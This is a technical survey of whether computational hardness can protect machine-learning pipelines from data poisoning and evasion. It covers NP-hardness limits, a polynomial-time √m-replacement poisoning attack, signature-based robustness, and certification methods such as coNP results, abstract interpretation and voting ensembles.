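On the half-moons data, the solver couldn't prove its attacks optimal for budgets of six or more flips. It still produced an attack and a valid certificate, but there was a gap between them, which the paper plots without giving a number. Exhaustive search can also prove optimality for budgets of up to about four flips, because there are 4,087,976 ways to flip at most four of 100 labels, few enough for a program to retrain these small models on every one. The full method therefore gives exact results for only slightly larger budgets.

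The certificates are nevertheless a large improvement on earlier methods, which bound the effect of poisoning separately at each training step. On these datasets, those methods could guarantee only a test accuracy of at least 0%. However, the exact method assumes a fixed starting point and a fixed order of the training rows, so a certificate for one random seed doesn't rule out a successful attack under another.

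In the iris test, tightening the relaxation made the upper bound improve faster but had little effect on the attacks the solver found. A local search that swapped a few poisoned rows for clean ones and retrained the model found strong attacks quickly. Most of the remaining work was proving that no attack was more damaging.

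## Judging what hardness means for defence

A proof that the best attack on a pipeline is NP-hard to find does not show that the pipeline is safe. For hardness to protect the pipeline, attacks would have to be hard to find on tables like the defender's own, and merely good attacks would have to be hard to find as well as the best one. The defender would also need a way to obtain a hard table. An NP-hardness proof does not establish any of these conditions.

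### What cryptography requires

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. Average-case hardness requires every fast algorithm to fail on most instances drawn at random from a stated distribution. Suppose tables whose first 100 yes/no cells are all "yes" encode 3-SAT formulas, and attacks on all other tables are trivial to find. The attack-design problem is then NP-hard, but a table with random cells encodes a formula with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

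The tables in hardness proofs are also unusual. In the nearest-neighbour construction, every test row is blank in all but three of its yes/no columns and has a guard row that copies it. A bank's loan records look nothing like this, so the proof gives little information about how hard those records are to attack.

Soltanalian's hardness result for neural networks with noisy weights lies between worst-case and average-case hardness. It uses smoothed analysis, in which an adversary picks the instance, random noise perturbs it, and the average is taken only over the noise. Smoothed analysis explains why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice even though its worst cases are slow. Verification remains hard with noise of standard deviation 1/2,048 on every weight, so the hard networks are not isolated cases. But they are still built from 3-SAT formulas, and the theorem does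 not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

Cryptography needs much more than worst-case hardness. To create an RSA key, a program multiplies two large random primes. Nobody has published a fast method for recovering the primes on an ordinary computer, and the owner of the key already has them. The program can therefore produce a new hard instance, with its solution, whenever someone needs a key. Factoring seems hard for almost every key, which is what RSA's security depends on, although it is not known to be NP-hard. An NP-hard problem, by contrast, might be easy on 99.99% of the instances that anyone meets.

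An encryption scheme must also prevent an attacker from partly succeeding. One that revealed seven-eighths of every message would be useless, but in the nearest-neighbour construction an attacker can quickly spoil seven-eighths of the test rows.

### A polynomial-time attack on typical tables

*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives the strongest argument against relying on hardness. It assumes that the m training rows are drawn independently from one distribution and correctly labelled, and that the learner is deterministic and runs in polynomial time. The attacker chooses one test row. Without any attack, the learner mislabels that row on a share μ of random training tables.

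They prove that a polynomial-time attacker can raise this error probability from μ to any chosen ρ below 1. The average number of training rows the attacker has to replace is at most

(2/μ) × √(m × ln(2/(1 − ρ))).

Every replacement row is correctly labelled and could have come from the distribution, so checking the labels won't reveal the attack. The attacker must be able to run the learner, draw new rows and look up their labels, but doesn't need to know how the learner works.

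| Training rows | Error before | Error after | Rows replaced, at most | Share of table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 90% | 3,462 | 35% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 90% | 34,616 | 3.5% |
| 100,000,000 | 10% | 90% | 346,164 | 0.35% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 99% | 460,361 | 46% |

A table with 100 times as many rows needs only ten times as many replacements, so the share of rows replaced falls as the table grows. The bound can be useless for small tables. With 1,000 rows, going from 10% to 90% gives a limit of 1,095 replacements, which is more than the number of rows in the table.

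The same method works against overall accuracy. If, for a constant share of random tables, the learner produces a model with too many errors, the attacker can make it produce such a model almost every time, again with a number of replacements proportional to √m.

### Why about √m replacements are enough

The square root comes from random variation. Suppose half of all borrowers live in cities, and a learner wrongly rejects a certain applicant whenever more than 5,050 of its 10,000 training rows are city borrowers. The number of city borrowers has a standard deviation of 50, so the learner makes this mistake on about 16% of random tables. Replacing 150 rural borrowers with city borrowers raises that share to about 98%. The general formula would allow about 2,700 replacements here, because it must hold for every learner.

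Most learners don't depend on one simple count, so the attacker in the proof goes through the table row by row and tracks the chance that the final model will mislabel the test row. The attacker estimates this chance by filling the remaining rows with random draws and training the model, many times over. The attack uses a threshold τ of roughly μ/√m and treats each row as follows.

- If some possible row would raise the chance by at least τ, the attacker inserts it.
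- If the row already there would lower the chance by at least τ, the attacker replaces it with the best row found.
- Otherwise, the attacker leaves the row alone.

Each replacement raises the attack's chance of success by at least about τ compared with a random draw. That chance starts at μ and can't exceed 1, so the attack makes at most about (1 − μ)/τ replacements on average, which is proportional to √m.

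Each row the attacker leaves alone moves the chance by less than τ, and on average these rows don't lower it. Over m rows, random steps of this size typically add up to about τ√m. The attacker picks τ to keep this total well below μ, so bad luck rarely brings the chance down to 0. Once the last row is in place, the model either labels the test row correctly or doesn't, so the chance must be 0 or 1, and it is nearly always 1.

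The attack runs in polynomial time, but its proved running time is impractical. It grows as m¹², which is 10³⁶ for 1,000 rows, before counting the other factors. An attacker could simulate far fewer tables, but would lose the guarantee. The theorem matters because it rules out a general defence based on the claim that no polynomial-time attacker can succeed.

The original theorem applies only when μ is fairly large. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, extend it to initial error probabilities as small as one over any fixed polynomial in m. If ε is the initial error probability and δ is the chance that the attack fails, the number of replacements is at most a constant times √(m × ln(1/(εδ))). For a million rows and a rise in error probability from 1% to 99%, the square root is about 3,035, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant. They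 also prove that an attacker who chooses all the tables to test in advance may need exponential time, so the attack has to use the result of each test to choose the next table.

These theorems don't rule out defences. If the learner labels a test row correctly on practically every random table, the attacker has almost no error to amplify. The theorems also assume the attacker can replace whole rows anywhere in the table, so they don't cover someone who can change only a few cells. They are compatible with the NP-hardness proofs because those proofs concern finding the best attack on specially built tables, often with narrow edit sets, while the √m attack only has to be a good one on a random table.

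### Robustness built from digital signatures

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that hardness can protect a model, but its results concern only evasion, not poisoning.

The construction starts with any classifier that is usually accurate but can be fooled by small changes to the input. Each input x comes with a digital signature and a verification key. Only the holder of the matching private key can sign x, but anyone can use the verification key to check the signature. The input stores the verification key in an error-correcting code, so the key can be recovered after a limited number of bits have changed. The new classifier recovers the key and checks the signature. It rejects the input if the signature is invalid, and otherwise gives the original classifier's answer.

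For example, suppose that changing 20 bits of x fools the original classifier, a signature has 200 bits, and the code can correct up to 1,000 changed bits. An attacker with unlimited computing power changes the 20 bits, then tries all 2²⁰⁰ possible signatures until one passes, which changes at most 220 bits. An attacker with realistic resources can't find a valid signature, and swapping in a different key, for which the attacker could sign, would take more than 1,000 changes. With a budget of 500 bits, only the unlimited attacker succeeds.

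The proof assumes that exponentially hard one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but take exponential time to reverse. Cryptographers routinely make such assumptions, though nobody has proved them.

Garg and colleagues give a second construction for classifiers that can't reject inputs. The label indicates whether the signature is valid, and each input contains many copies of the signature. Attackers with unlimited computing power can push the error rate to 50%, while those with realistic computing power can barely raise it.

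Both constructions are far from ordinary tabular learning. The first needs a data source that signs every input, and the second needs a label that nobody would want to predict. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a natural task such as image classification can have this kind of protection.

The idea is even harder to apply to poisoning. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody also prove a theorem about evasion, but it doesn't cover signed inputs because it requires the parts of an input to be independent of each other, and the signature depends on x. Their poisoning theorem only requires the training rows to be independent, so it still applies when each row is signed. In the first construction, each row also gets its own new key, so anyone can generate correctly signed rows.

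A bank could instead sign all its records with one secret key. An attacker with access to the database but not the key couldn't alter a record unnoticed, or create the replacement rows that the √m attack needs. This is ordinary data authentication, and it works with any learner. It wouldn't stop a borrower from lying about their income before the bank signs the record, and it wouldn't reveal deleted rows unless the bank signs the table as a whole.

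### Robustness of this kind needs average-case hardness

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If attackers with unlimited computation succeed noticeably more often than polynomial-time attackers against some learner, then some fast program generates Boolean formulas that are almost always satisfiable, but for which polynomial-time algorithms almost never find a satisfying assignment.

The proof uses a program that draws training data, trains the model, draws a test input, and writes "some allowed change to this input fools the model" as a Boolean formula. Suppose such a change exists for 50% of test inputs, but fast attackers find one for only 10%. Then half the formulas are satisfiable, but fast algorithms solve only 10% of all the formulas. The program widens this gap by combining many formulas. It requires solutions to at least 30% of a large batch, which almost always exist, and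 then combines several such batches so that fast algorithms almost never solve them all.

The argument also works for poisoning if the learner is deterministic and runs in polynomial time, because a formula can then express "some allowed edit to this table makes the trained model mislabel this row". The proof also requires fast ways to draw training data and to check that an edit is allowed.

An NP-hardness proof doesn't provide a generator of hard formulas. Such a generator still wouldn't be enough for most cryptography, which usually needs hard formulas produced together with their solutions. Garg and colleagues leave open whether robustness that relies on computational hardness would also yield one-way functions.

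Hardness can help attackers too. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study evasion when one side has much more computing power than the other, measured by circuit size S. They prove that for every classification task that a circuit somewhat smaller than √S can learn, at least one of two things exists. The first is a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S. The second is an attack of size about S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, using inputs that those defenders can't distinguish from normal ones. They use public-key encryption to build a task where such an attack exists, so the attacker benefits from a cryptographic assumption.

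### Proving that no attack exists

Hardness also makes it difficult for defenders to prove that their table is safe. The class coNP contains the decision problems whose "no" instances have short evidence that an algorithm can check quickly. If retraining is fast, deciding whether a table is safe is in coNP, because a successful attack is evidence that it is not. When deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete, deciding whether none exists is coNP-complete, meaning that it is in coNP and at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Marro and Lombardi draw this conclusion for changes to a neural network's input. It also applies to the label-flipping problem of Gupta and colleagues, where deciding whether an attacker needs at least κ flips is coNP-complete.

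A polynomial-time method that correctly decided whether any given table is safe from attack would also solve the attack problem, since one could reverse its answers. If P ≠ NP, no such method exists.

Safety may also be harder to prove than vulnerability. An attacker can demonstrate a successful attack by retraining the model once, but a defender who has ruled out every attack might have no proof much shorter than the record of the search. If every safe table had a short proof of safety, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. An attacker can also find an attack through a lucky guess, while the defender's proof has to cover every allowed edit.

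Defenders can avoid this problem by accepting that some safe tables will go uncertified. Sosnin and colleagues call a certification method *sound* if it never certifies a false claim, and *complete* if it certifies every true one. The coNP result rules out a method that is sound, complete and fast on every table, but not one that is sound and fast and sometimes answers "unknown".

In the earlier loan table, for example, the boundary starts at 45, and the attacker can raise three incomes, which would move it up by 2, 3 and 4. Adding these rises shows that the boundary must stay between 45 and 54, so no attack can make the bank reject an applicant who earns 55. The calculation takes one pass through the table.

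The second question is whether the attacker can place the boundary between 52.5 and 53.5. The correct answer is no, because no combination of the rises adds up to 8. But the range from 45 to 54 includes 53, so the simple method returns "unknown". With many rows, this was the question that contained the NP-complete subset-sum problem. The method stays fast because it doesn't work out which totals inside the range are possible.

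Published certificates use more elaborate versions of the same idea. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) replaces the training problem and the set of allowed edits with simpler convex problems that include every real attack and some impossible ones. If none of these can do the damage, no real attack can. The method works with unmodified standard training algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam. However, small overestimates can build up over many training steps until the guarantee is meaningless, as in the earlier experiments where such methods could certify only 0% accuracy.

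*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019) applies abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs, to whole sets of possible training tables at once. For example, suppose a leaf of a decision tree has 60 "yes" rows and 40 "no" rows, and an attacker removes any ten of them. Subtracting ten from 60 shows that at least 50 "yes" rows remain, against at most 40 "no" rows, so the leaf still predicts "yes". This avoids checking about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten rows. A full certificate also has to account for edits that change the splits higher up in the tree.

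### Choosing a learner that is easier to certify

A defender can also choose a learner whose predictions are easy to certify. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) study attackers who know the test row and have unlimited computing power. They assume that some rule in a known class labels all the clean data correctly, and that the class is learnable without an attack. They prove that if the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the number of training rows, a learner can remain accurate on most test rows and certify its predictions. If the budget is a fixed fraction of the training rows, no such general guarantee is possible, even for linear classifiers.

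Their positive result builds on a voting method by Levine and Feizi. Suppose a learner splits a million rows among 10,000 small models, using a fixed rule that depends only on each row's contents. Replacing one row affects at most two models, the one that loses the old row and the one that gains the new row. A thousand replacements can therefore change at most 2,000 votes. If the models vote 7,500 to 2,500, the winner keeps at least 5,500 votes and the prediction stays the same. Checking this only requires counting votes, but about 100 rows must be enough to train each model usefully.

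A budget of √m grows more slowly than m, so this guarantee covers the same number of replacements as the attack by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody. The two results are consistent because voting among many accurate models makes the initial error probability on most test rows extremely small, so the attack has almost nothing to amplify. The protection comes from limiting each row's influence and would hold even if P = NP.

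### What a security reviewer may conclude

All the conclusions in this table apply only to the pipeline, edit set, budget and damage target in the theorem.

| Result | Permitted conclusion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning is a bilevel problem, or has exponentially many candidate edits | Trying every edit may be impractical | Whether a fast method exists |
| Finding the best attack is NP-hard | No polynomial-time method is right on every table, if P ≠ NP | Whether this table is easy to attack, and whether good attacks are easy to find |
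| Approximating the best attack beyond some factor is NP-hard | No polynomial-time method can guarantee a better factor on every table, if P ≠ NP | Damage up to that factor, and better results on particular tables |
| The problem stays hard under small random noise | Hard instances don't depend on exact numerical coincidences | Whether typical tables are hard |
| The problem is hard on average for a stated distribution | Efficient attackers usually fail on tables from that distribution | Tables from any other source |
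| A cryptographic assumption implies robustness | Efficient attackers who stay within the edit limit almost never gain anything, if the assumption is true | Attackers who can make larger edits or obtain the secret key |
| Certifying safety is coNP-complete | No polynomial-time method can certify every safe table and no unsafe one, if P ≠ NP | Sound certificates for many individual tables |
| A polynomial-time attack provably works on random tables | Computational hardness can't protect a learner that meets the theorem's assumptions | Whether the attack is fast enough to use, and learners with very small initial error |
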